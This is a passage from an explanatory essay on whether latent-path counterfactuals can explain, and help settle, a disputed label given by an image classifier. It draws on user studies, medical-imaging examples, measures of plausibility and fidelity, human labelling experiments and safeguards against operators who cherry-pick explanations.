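Some correlations were stronger within one dataset but didn't carry over to the others. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other measures correlated negatively with some of the ratings, between -0.38 and -0.64. For obesity, several correlations were positive, between 0.37 and 0.52. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations imply the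 opposite preferences. Either way, there was no consistent pattern across the datasets.

Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of predictive model, and the best kind still did worse, on average, than predicting the mean rating every time. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so weaker ones may exist. It also used tabular data, and people may judge pictures differently. Still, a path method's better scores on proximity and plausibility don't show that the writer of the 7 would prefer its row or learn more from it.

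### Do readers become better at spotting mistakes?

An explanation could be useful without being well liked, if it made people more confident in the classifier when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested this with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. (The more experienced one has the same initials as a co-author.) The radiologists looked at 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions, 40 for each condition. In half of them, the condition was labeled absent in the dataset, so the detection counted as a false positive.

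Each radiologist saw every case twice, once with three ordinary saliency maps and once with the Latent Shift video and its map. They rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. An ideal explanation would lead them to give every correct prediction a 5 and every false positive a 1.

| Predictions | Change in confidence with the video | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.15 (standard deviation 0.95) | 0.01 |
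| False positive | +0.04 (standard deviation 1.06) | 0.57 |

The video raised confidence in correct predictions by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it didn't lower confidence in wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues expected lower ratings for false positives and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. Catching mistakes depends on the difference between the two changes, which is 0.11 on a five-point scale. If all 240 ratings in each group were independent, that difference would have a standard error of roughly 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. The small p-value in the first row shows only that the radiologists trusted correct predictions more with the video.

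Results looked more promising for two of the six conditions in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a later account of the same experiment. For a mass in the lung, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For atelectasis, where part of the lung has lost its air, the changes were +0.23 and −0.03. These results need to be replicated because they are the best two of the six and each number is based on 40 ratings.

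The result on masses had a concrete reason, though. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. In the video, the port shrank as the score fell, so the radiologists could see at once what the classifier had responded to. An equivalent for the disputed 7 would be a row in which only a speck from the scanner changes. Other videos left more to interpretation. One radiologist became sure that the classifier sometimes detected a collapsed lung "just because there is a chest tube", a treatment for the condition. That is plausible, but the videos alone don't prove it.

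More recent studies with people leave the same gap. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment on house prices that randomly assigned people to get no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual given as an interval. Only the interval version significantly improved understanding and trust over the control group, and the study didn't confirm earlier findings in favour of single counterfactuals. Like an interval, a latent path shows a range of inputs with their scores, but a house described by numbers is very different from a row of digits.

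*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), which is closer in subject, studied 24 participants using explanations of a bird classifier. In one explanation, they could change an attribute of the bird and see the edited picture with the classifier's new prediction. The explanations were mock-ups, which kept the presentation controlled but meant that participants didn't see the blurs and sudden jumps of a real generator.

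### Contested labels

None of these studies used inputs whose labels someone had contested. Ilanchezian and colleagues kept only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, which excludes the cases that lead to complaints. Ojeda and colleagues use a dispute as their main example, but they do not report testing it with people.

The X-ray study comes closest to testing disputed labels, because the classifier and the recorded label disagreed in half of its cases. But the experiment treated the recorded label as the truth and counted any confidence radiologists had in a "false positive" as a mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some of those labels may have been wrong, in which case radiologists who agreed with the classifier were right but were scored as wrong. One radiologist also said they had not counted a *resolved* pneumothorax as a pneumothorax. Whoever labelled the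 dataset may have followed a different rule, and neither of them could have learned which rule to use from a video of the classifier's behaviour.

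## What does a path reveal about the classifier, and what does it leave out?

The score under each picture in a row is the classifier's actual output for that picture, whichever generator drew it. So if the label changes between two neighbouring pictures, the difference between them was enough to change it. Anyone with access to the same version of the classifier can check this by running the pictures through it again.

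That claim is narrower than it sounds, because the difference includes every pixel that changed, not only the stroke that the writer notices. A small part of that difference might have been enough to change the label, and other changes might also have worked. The row of images is also less trustworthy than its individual scores, because training can hide places where the score stalls or reverses, and the image shown for the disputed digit may be a reconstruction with a different score from the original.

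### A fault that generated pictures exposed

Even with these limits, generated counterfactuals have helped uncover real faults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained the classifiers the way several published systems had been trained, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. In one dataset, the 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

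DeGrave and colleagues wanted to find out what the classifiers might have learned instead of the disease, so they trained generative adversarial networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed laterality markers, which identify the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label.

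This didn't show which of the changes mattered to the classifiers. The generators had learned from the differences between the two collections, not from the classifiers, so they would have altered the markers even if the classifiers ignored them. To test the markers that had changed in the generated pictures, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between X-rays by hand. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size, which showed that the classifiers used the markers.

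These were single counterfactuals, not paths. A path would have shown the marker gradually appearing as the lungs grew cloudier, and someone would still have had to separate the two changes.

### Equally accurate classifiers can behave differently

Counterfactuals can also reveal differences between classifiers that accuracy doesn't. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) took large pretrained encoders, which turn a picture or a text into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each. Starting from each test example's features, they moved in small steps in the direction that raised the runner-up class's score. They stopped when the label changed or after a fixed number of steps, and they stayed within a fixed distance of the start. The flip rate is the share of examples whose label changed.

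For each dataset, they compared the encoders whose accuracies were closest. They also kept some encoders fixed and retrained only the last layer from new random weights.

| Data | What differs | Gap in accuracy | Gap in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Encoder (ResNet-50 or ViT) | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | Encoder (ResNet-50 or ViT) | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Film reviews | Encoder (BERT or RoBERTa) | 0.00 | 0.19 |
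| MNIST digits | Last layer, on ViT | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | Last layer, on ViT | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Film reviews | Last layer, on BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |

In the lower three rows, each gap is the largest difference among the retrained layers.

The gap of 0.65 on MNIST is striking, but the search may account for some of it. Both encoders had the same maximum distance, although one may spread its features over much larger distances than the other. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of the models was broadly stable when they changed the search settings, with larger shifts for the maximum distance and the step size than for the choice of optimiser. The retrained layers are a cleaner comparison because they share the same features. (Even there, a layer with larger weights takes longer steps, so it can get further before the steps run out.)

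A row explains only one version of a classifier, so the person who wrote the disputed 7 needs a row from the version that gave the label. If the operator retrains the last layer after the complaint, the new version may be just as accurate and still require a different change to reach the label 7.

The experiments changed features without generating pictures, so they don't show how different the visible rows would be. Some flips also ended at points with few real examples of the new class nearby. Gemou and colleagues count these separately as "unsupported" and caution that a change in the features may not correspond to any sensible input.

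### When two features change together

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of tokens by colour alone, labelling red tokens A and blue tokens B. The data contain 475 red circles, 475 blue squares, 25 red squares and 25 blue circles. Someone disputes the label of a red circle, and an autoencoder generates a row of pictures from that circle to a blue square.

In 95% of the pictures, the colour predicts the shape. An autoencoder with a short code can therefore save space by storing both in one number. As that number rises, the decoder makes the token bluer and its corners sharper:

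| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red | Reddish purple | Purple | Bluish purple | Blue |
| Corners | None | Faint | Rounded | Fairly sharp | Sharp |
| Score for B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A viewer who watches the corners sharpen as the score rises will probably conclude that shape matters. Nothing in the row contradicts this. A different classifier that responded only to shape could give the same five pictures the same five scores. To tell the two classifiers apart, someone has to change one feature and keep the other fixed:

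| Picture | Score for B if only colour matters | Score for B if only shape matters |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Red square | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Blue circle | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blue square | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The row runs from a red circle to a blue square. It never includes a red square or a blue circle, the cases on which the two classifiers disagree.

Current medical image generators have the same problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a disease to a real chest X-ray in response to a text prompt. When the researchers requested fluid in the lungs, radiologists who hadn't seen the prompts also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the resulting images, compared with 35% to 50% for the other requested conditions. This makes medical sense because heart trouble often causes fluid in the lungs, but it complicates any test of a classifier.

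Cooke and colleagues used the tool on four existing classifiers. Adding one condition to a picture changed the predictions for all the others, which they take as a sign that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another. When the added condition is fluid in the lungs, a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct, because the heart in the edited picture usually is enlarged. A higher score for a hernia is harder to explain this way. The conclusion depends on an accurate record of what else the generator changed, and here radiologists made that record by looking at the pictures.

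### Measuring the influence of one factor

O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, put a number on how much a feature influences a classifier. They use a measure called information flow. To calculate it, one sets a feature by hand, lets everything else vary as usual, and works out how much the setting reveals about the label. For a feature $u$ with a few possible values and a label $Y$, it is

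$$I(u\to Y)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_Y p\bigl(Y\mid do(u)\bigr)\,\log_2\frac{p\bigl(Y\mid do(u)\bigr)}{\sum_{u'}p(u')\,p\bigl(Y\mid do(u')\bigr)}$$

where $do(u)$ means that someone has set the feature to $u$, regardless of what would normally determine it.

For the tokens, setting the colour to red always gives A and setting it to blue always gives B. The fraction is 1/0.5 each time, so the flow from colour to label is 1 bit. Setting the shape leaves the colour red half the time, so circles and squares both get the label A half the time. The fraction is then 0.5/0.5 and the flow is 0. Mutual information, the usual measure of association in the data, is 0.71 bits for shape and label, because most squares are blue. The viewer of the row also saw this association.

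O’Shaughnessy and colleagues build this into a VAE. They divide the code into $\alpha$, which should control what the classifier responds to, and $\beta$, which should control everything else. Training then maximises

$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,D\bigl(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $X$ is the real data and $D$ measures how closely the generated pictures match the real ones. The first term is ordinary mutual information. They prove that it equals information flow here, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent of each other by design.

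For a classifier that separates 3s from 8s, $\alpha$ was one number and $\beta$ was seven. Changing $\alpha$ closed the loops of a 3 to make an 8, while the slant and thickness stayed the same. The $\beta$ numbers shown changed slant and thickness without changing the label. On pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing one number in each picture's code with a random value lowered the classifier's accuracy significantly when the number belonged to $\alpha$ and hardly at all when it belonged to $\beta$. Unlike tests that paint over pixels, this test uses only pictures that the decoder can produce. However, training requires the classifier's gradient as well as its scores.

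However, independent factors can't separate features that go together in the data. If $\alpha$ controlled only colour and $\beta$ only shape, a quarter of the generated tokens would be blue circles, compared with 2.5% of the real ones, and the $D$ term would penalise the mismatch. If $\alpha$ controls colour and the generated tokens match the data, then switching $\alpha$ from red to blue must also change the shape in at least 90% of cases, so the viewer sees the same ambiguous row as before. The flow from $\alpha$ to the label is still correctly 1 bit, even though $\alpha$ doesn't control only colour.

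O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading depends on their modelling choices and suggest relaxing the independence assumption in future work. For the tokens, recolouring a circle by hand is simpler. Changing one feature at a time is harder with handwriting, because there is no slider that straightens the foot of a 7 without changing its slant.

### Plausibility against fidelity

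A realistic row may also leave out what the classifier responds to. Browne and Swift stress that finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example are the same mathematical problem. Searching through a decoder adds a condition unrelated to the classifier, which is that the result must be an image the decoder can produce. If an unrestricted search returns invisible noise and the restricted one returns a neat 7, the difference comes from the decoder.

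This puts plausibility in conflict with fidelity, which is how far the explanation reflects what the classifier responds to. If scanner specks caused the wrong label and the decoder can't draw them, the cause will be missing from the row of pictures, even though every picture may look realistic and every score is real. Chowdhury and colleagues have the same concern about generative counterfactuals.

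Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, illustrate the problem with a simple digit classifier that is more than 90% accurate. They used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed returned a picture almost identical to the 9. A method that looks for confident predictions returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, returned a believable 7. The classifier gave all three a very high score for 7, so agreement with its scores can't decide which picture explains it best. (Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" for that agreement and "faithfulness" for what this discussion calls fidelity.)

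They propose that a good counterfactual should look like a typical 7 *according to the classifier*. To find such pictures, they start from random pixels and repeatedly change them in the direction that raises the classifier's raw output for 7, adding some noise at each step. A counterfactual has high fidelity if it is close, on average, to a sample of these pictures, and high plausibility if it is close to real 7s.

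Their method, ECCCo, searches for a changed version $x'$ of the input $x$ that gets the desired label $y'$. It does this without a separate generator, by minimising

$$L(x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired label, and the second penalises distance from the original. $E$ is the energy, defined as minus the raw output for the desired class, so it is low for pictures that the classifier scores highly for that class. $\Omega$ penalises uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which finds a set of reasonable labels for an input using held-out data, and the penalty grows when that set has more than one label.

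The comparison with REVISE includes these average distances, where lower is better:

| Data and classifier | From the classifier's own samples: ECCCo | REVISE | From real examples: ECCCo | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.420 | 0.301 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.387 | 0.301 |
| House prices, ordinary networks | 3.69 | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.58 |
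| House prices, networks also trained to generate data | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The house price results fit the argument well. For ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are closer to what the classifier has learned and much further from real data. For networks that have also learned to generate data, the two methods nearly agree, because what these networks have learned conflicts less with the real data. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals only when the classifier has learned what plausible data look like.

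The evidence on digits is much weaker. The gap in fidelity is 2% for the simple network, and for the convolutional one the scores are equal to three decimal places. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that produces the samples. A version of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary was slightly less faithful for the simple network (0.246) but far more plausible (0.306). This restriction discards some of the variation in the data, as does a decoder with a short code. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable classifiers may be sensitive to the variation that the restriction discards.

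Using energy to define what a classifier has learned has a deeper problem. Raw outputs of 1 and 3 for two classes give scores of 0.12 and 0.88, and so do raw outputs of 5 and 7. Ordinary training depends only on the scores, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the outputs, which can vary from picture to picture. Two classifiers could give identical scores to every possible picture and still have different "typical" pictures of a 7. Training a network to generate data as well as classify it helps fix the level, so energy makes most sense as a measure for the classifiers that show the least conflict.

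*Counterfactual Training* (2026) starts from the same definitions of faithful and plausible counterfactuals but changes the classifier. It generates counterfactuals during training and uses them to align what the classifier learns with plausible explanations. This may make future labels easier to explain, but it can't explain a label that an earlier classifier gave.

### Why "30% of the way" is not a distance

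The number given to the point where the label changes depends on how the program spaces the steps, so a change at the third of ten steps does not mean that the disputed digit was 30% of the way from a 7. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the path, with the label changing at $t=0.3$. Renumbering the same points with $s=t^2$ puts the change at 0.09, and $s=\sqrt t$ puts it at 0.55, but the pictures, their order and their scores stay the same. Any renumbering that keeps the ends fixed and never runs backwards is allowed, so the change can fall at any number between 0 and 1.

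The autoencoder's latent space has no natural spacing either. One could stretch part of it and adjust the encoder and decoder to compensate, and they would still reconstruct every picture as before. But straight lines and even steps through the stretched part would then produce different pictures.

Measuring how much the pictures change avoids this problem. Suppose each of the first three steps changes the picture by 4 units and each of the remaining seven changes it by 1. The label then changes after 12 of 19 units, or 63% of the way. Renumbering the steps doesn't alter that figure, but it might change if we measured in the features of a robust network instead of in pixels, took another route, or chose another representative 7.

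Even a proper path length gives only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. If the writer's own digit is 12 units along the path from the picture where the label changes, the boundary is at most 12 units away. It may be far closer in a direction the decoder can't produce, as adversarial examples show. Gemou and colleagues estimate the distance without a path, by dividing the gap between the two highest raw outputs by the slope of that gap. For example, a gap of 1.2 and a slope of 3 give a distance of 0.4. This distance is measured in one encoder's features, so comparing it with a distance in another encoder's features would mean little.

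### The computation inside the network

A path consists of inputs and outputs. One network might detect strokes while another compares the whole digit with stored examples. If both give the same score to every picture on the path, the path is identical for both. Someone who wants to predict how each network will treat an unusual digit outside the path may need to know which method it uses.

Browne and Swift argue that explaining such networks requires knowing what their internal units represent. They imagine a counterfactual about the inside of the network, in which a picture was labelled "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and 0.87 would have changed the label to "car". But many units have no clear meaning. In one case they cite, the same unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A latent path avoids this problem by using pictures that people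 can recognise, but the features a viewer names are the viewer's own interpretation and may not correspond to anything in the network.

### Checks that strengthen the inference

It is useful to build the row again with a second generator. In *ECCCos from the Black Box*, an early draft of the work on ECCCo, Altmeyer ran REVISE twice to turn an 8 into a 3. The result was convincing with a well-trained VAE and implausible with a poorly trained one. If two autoencoders with different designs both straighten the foot just before the label changes, the foot is less likely to be a quirk of one decoder. But if both were trained on the same tokens, both will change colour and shape together, so the second generator should ideally be trained on data in which the suspected features vary separately.

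A more powerful generator isn't necessarily a better check. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models using any of three generators, warns that a more expressive generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast that gives the measure its meaning. It therefore tests the generator directly by checking whether held-out data fall within the predicted ranges as often as they should. The generator's uncertainty was most clearly wrong for the kinds of data on which the explanations had scored best. The equivalent test for digits is to measure, before looking at the classifier's scores, how well the decoder rebuilds unseen 7s like the disputed one.

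*Several endpoints* help to separate the features the label depends on from those that one representative happens to have. If the writer's row ends at a crossed 7, a crossbar has to appear somewhere in it. But if five rows end at five different 7s, only two of them crossed, and the foot straightens before the label changes in all five, the crossbar can't be necessary. For the tokens, random endpoints are a poor choice because 95% of blue tokens are square. One of the 25 blue circles is a much better endpoint, since a row from a red circle to a blue circle doesn't have to change the shape. If the score for B rises just as much, colour was enough. The decoder may still sharpen the corners partway along, so the pictures need checking too.

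The remaining check is to apply the same method to a deliberately altered classifier. Cohen and colleagues did this by randomising their classifier's weights, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the same kind of test when discussing written descriptions of a model's internal states. If a path's pictures don't depend on the classifier, only the scores can differ. A randomised classifier is an easy test to pass, though, because its scores will usually look nothing like the original's.

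A harder test uses classifiers that each rely on a known feature. Before showing a row of tokens to anyone, an operator could train one classifier to respond only to colour and another to respond only to shape, then run both on the row. If their scores match, the row can't support a conclusion about either feature, however clear it looks.

Cooke and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on X-rays. They trained a new classifier on a mixture of real and edited pictures and gave it the same test as the existing classifiers. Most of the unwanted changes in predictions disappeared, so the edited pictures alone can't have caused them. Learning to ignore the editing tool's artefacts might explain that result, but it doesn't explain why the new classifier also did better than a comparable one on real X-rays from other hospitals for five of the six conditions. The new classifier also had a new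 fault. Every edited picture in its training had exactly one added disease, and it tended to score one disease too low when another was present.

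## Can a path settle the dispute?

The person who wrote the 7 wants to know why the classifier called the digit a 2, and whether it is a 2. A row of pictures with the classifier's scores underneath can help with the first question, but it can't answer the second, because every score comes from the classifier whose label is in dispute.

The second question also needs a standard for what counts as right. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that a digit is a 7 by its creator's intent if someone asked for a 7, even if most other people see a 1. If the digit belongs to a phone number, the intended digit is the right one, because only one number reaches the writer. If it is an exam answer, the examiner may have to go by what a reader would see. The two sides have to agree on a standard first, because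 a row of pictures can't show which one to use.

### One curve, three disputes

Suppose a classifier that only separates 2s from 7s scores a row of six pictures, running from a plain 2 to a plain 7. The writer's digit is the third picture. The lower rows of the table give invented percentages of people who would read each picture as a 7, for three different kinds of dispute:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 (disputed) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
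|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score for 7 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Readers, if the classifier is wrong | 0% | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Readers, if the reference label is wrong | 0% | 0% | 5% | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Readers, if the digit is ambiguous | 0% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

In the case where the classifier is wrong, nearly everyone reads the disputed digit as a 7, but the classifier doesn't change its label until the fifth picture. The third and fourth pictures are 7s that it mislabels. If the foot straightens between the fourth and fifth pictures, a curled foot is a plausible cause of the error.

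If the reference label is wrong, the digit is recorded as a 7, perhaps because a clerk mistyped it, but nearly everyone reads it as a 2. The classifier is then correct, and its label changes at about the same place in the row as readers' judgments do. Ojeda and colleagues assume a misclassified input, so their series would explain an error the classifier didn't make. The series would look just as convincing, because the foot would still straighten and the score would still rise.

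Some reference labels in MNIST are wrong. Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel about 3,000 of its digits, and the majority label differed from the original for about 3% of them. They deliberately included many difficult digits, so the rate for the whole collection is probably lower.

If the digit is ambiguous, readers split evenly, and neither label is right judging by what readers see. The writer's intent could still decide which label is right. Otherwise, whoever required a single answer may be at fault, and the sensible remedy is to ask the writer to write the digit again.

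The classifier's scores are the same in all three cases, so its curve can't tell them apart. A score of 0.5 for the disputed digit wouldn't prove that it was ambiguous either. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, measured how evenly a standard network's scores were spread over the ten digits for each picture, and how evenly people's answers were spread. The correlation between the two was only 0.08. After they trained the network further on people's answers, it rose to 0.74, so people's doubts were predictable from the pictures, but the original network's scores barely reflected them. (They had generated the pictures to lie near classifiers' decision boundaries, so the correlation could be higher for ordinary digits.)

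### Asking people where the digit changes

Telling the three cases apart requires asking people to label the pictures. An independent organiser could shuffle the generated pictures, remove the scores, mix in some real digits, and show them to readers who know nothing about the dispute. Ideally, no reader would see two pictures from the same row, because one might influence how they read the other. The pictures should include the writer's original digit, since the decoder's reconstruction of it may look different.

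The organiser can then fit a curve to the answers:

$$P(\text{7}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(t-t_h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the position along the path, $t_h$ is the readers' switching point, where half of them say 7, and $\beta$ is how sharply they switch. The classifier switches at $t_c$, and the disputed digit is at $t_d$. If readers switch before the disputed digit and the classifier switches after it ($t_h<t_d<t_c$), the classifier is probably wrong. If both switch after it, the reference label is more likely to be wrong than the classifier. If $t_d$ is close to $t_h$ and the readers' curve is shallow, the digit is ambiguous.

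Renumbering the pictures doesn't affect this comparison, because it can't change the order of the three points. But with only six readers, an ambiguous digit can look clear. If people in general are evenly split on the digit, there is a 22% chance that at least five of the six will agree. Even with 30 readers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

The closest existing experiment is in Hu, DuTell and colleagues' *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026). They mixed the encodings of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 300 pictures from the mixtures, varying how strongly the prompt steered the generator. Nineteen people each saw every picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight standard image classifiers scored the same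 pictures.

At a medium steering strength, people switched from "duck" to "rabbit" when the mix was 48% rabbit, while the classifiers switched between 40% and 46%. People would therefore tend to see a duck in a picture that was 47% rabbit, while all eight classifiers would favour "rabbit". The classifiers favoured rabbits more than people did at every strength tested. The differences were smaller when Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, and AlexNet, an old classifier, favoured elephants.

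The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers are bad at recognizing ducks. Hu and colleagues counted only two of the classifiers' 1,000 classes as ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and some of the generated ducks may not have fitted either. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated pictures. In a dispute, a gap between readers and the classifier could likewise come from the decoder, if it adds patterns that affect the classifier's output but that readers don't notice.

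People who must choose between two classes also can't report that an image looks like something else. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), people saw blends of images from two classes, without being told which two, and estimated the mixture of classes in each. Their estimates correlated with the true proportions (0.52), but they assigned 38.3% of the probability to classes that weren't in the blend. People who judge a row of images from 2 to 7 should therefore be able to answer "3" or "not a digit". If many of them give such answers for the middle images, the path has left the two classes, and its switching point means little.

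### What people see in digits from an autoencoder

Pavlovic and colleagues offered all of these answers, and half of their pictures came from a process much like the one that makes a latent path. They used Ambiguous-MNIST, an existing collection made by mixing the codes of two digits and decoding the result with a variational autoencoder. Each picture's label came from a classifier's scores. They recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and excluded anyone who failed one of three easy test pictures. Each picture received about six sets of answers.

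| | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which everyone agreed | 60% | 19% |
| Pictures whose majority label differed from the original | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of people who were unsure about some digit | 14% | 42% |

For a third of the generated pictures, the classifier-based label was not the one most people chose. This is a reason to be wary of using a classifier's scores to decide what a generated digit shows. The fraction doesn't estimate how often a typical latent path would mislead, because the makers of the collection selected for ambiguity, and Pavlovic and colleagues selected for a range of difficulty. With only six readers per picture, some majorities could also have gone the other way by chance.

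Networks trained on the classifier-based labels learned the same mismatch. Among the pictures on which people disagreed, LeNet, a small network, matched 88% of the classifier-based labels but only 56% of the human majority labels. Training on the full spread of people's answers raised its match with the human majority to 65%. An operator could use such a network as a cheaper substitute for human readers, but it would still disagree with the human majority on about a third of the disputed pictures, which are the ones that matter most.

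Pavlovic and colleagues found no notable regional differences among readers in France, Germany and the United States. They recruited from these countries partly because many Europeans cross their 7s, which might affect how they read the digit.

Individuals differ, though. Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate about 20,000 digits near classifiers' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted those answers about 5 percentage points more accurately than a network adjusted to the whole group, and this individual adjustment improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. A single expert reader, even an honest one, may therefore have a switching point that most people don't share.

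Their pictures also show how hard it is to make a digit that is ambiguous between exactly two classes. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted such a picture as a success if each of the two digits also got at least 10% of the answers. Each picture got about six answers, so one dissenting answer was usually enough, and a picture could count as a success even if nearly everyone read it as the same digit.

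Reviewers who know the intended classes are poor judges of ambiguity. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a different autoencoder for making ambiguous digits. Its creators checked 300 of its pictures and considered only a few bad. One borderline picture was recognisable as both a 1 and a 4, but only to someone who knew it was meant to be both. Pavlovic and colleagues rejected this collection because most of its pictures looked like two digits laid over each other, which isn't how handwriting becomes ambiguous. People reading a disputed digit shouldn't know beforehand that the choice is between a 2 and a 7.

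Some pairs of classes have no natural middle. According to the same work, realistic ambiguity is impossible between most kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. People can still say where a boot stops looking like a boot on the path to a shirt, but no real garment's label depends on their answer.

None of these digit experiments followed a row of pictures from one class to another, so they don't show where the label would switch on a path like the writer's. They do support asking people directly about the disputed digit. If 29 out of 30 readers call it a 7, that is strong evidence about how people read it, even without a path. Having people label the rest of the row would show which neighbouring pictures the classifier also gets wrong, and so how far its error extends.

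### How the explaining party can favour its case

The operator of the classifier usually produces the row and has reasons to want the label to look sensible. An operator could choose a representative 2 with a curled foot like the writer's, and a representative 7 with a crossbar and very thick strokes. The disputed digit would then look much more like the 2 than the 7. The writer's expert could choose examples that make it look more like the 7, and the scores in both rows would still be real.

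An operator doesn't have to fake a row that makes the label look reasonable, because there are so many to choose from. Five representatives, three autoencoders and four random draws of the codes give 60 rows. If one row in 20 makes the label look reasonable, the chance that at least one of 60 independent rows will do so is 95%. Rows from the same autoencoder aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but an operator can always generate more rows.

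*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer who knows which counterfactual method an auditor will use can also train the classifier so that the method gives misleading results. The attack worked on several common methods, including Wachter and colleagues' search. A companion paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), extends the warning to methods that score the importance of each feature, so replacing the row with a saliency map wouldn't remove the risk.

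These attacks concern neural networks and ordinary counterfactual searches, not latent paths between chosen endpoints. Slack and colleagues called for counterfactuals that stay the same when the input changes slightly. The shared prototypes of Jiang and colleagues meet this requirement, but nobody has shown that this would prevent an attack by a designer who trained the classifier with those prototypes in mind.

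Most of the simpler tricks stop working if someone fixes the choices before seeing the results:

| Choice | How it could favour one side | What to fix or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A retrained version may need a different change to reach 7 | Keep a copy of the version that gave the label |
| Representatives | An unusual 7 makes the disputed digit look far from its class | Draw several at random from correctly labelled digits, and add any that the writer asks for |
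| Generator | Training it through the classifier can remove doubtful pictures | Disclose its training data and the weight of every penalty, and show a row made without them |
| Route | The order of the changes affects which one seems to flip the label | Name the route beforehand, and score the main changes separately where possible |
| Sampling | An operator can rerun the program or leave out awkward pictures | Fix the random seed and the number of pictures, and keep every row |
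| Readers | A party can pick readers or questions that suit it | Let someone independent recruit them, and fix the question, the number of readers and the deciding threshold |

The last row guards against more than bribery. Wei and colleagues also used networks adjusted to individuals to generate pictures that two particular people would read differently, and this worked better than choosing pictures at random. A party that knew the readers' habits could in principle do the same.

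The best time to fix these choices is when the classifier goes into service, before any dispute arises. But this could reveal the explanation method to the designer, and the attack that Slack and colleagues describe depends on the designer knowing it. A third party could prevent this by choosing the generator and the rule for drawing representatives, and revealing them only after the operator has handed over a final copy of the classifier.

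### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but neither of the two main provisions requires a generated path.

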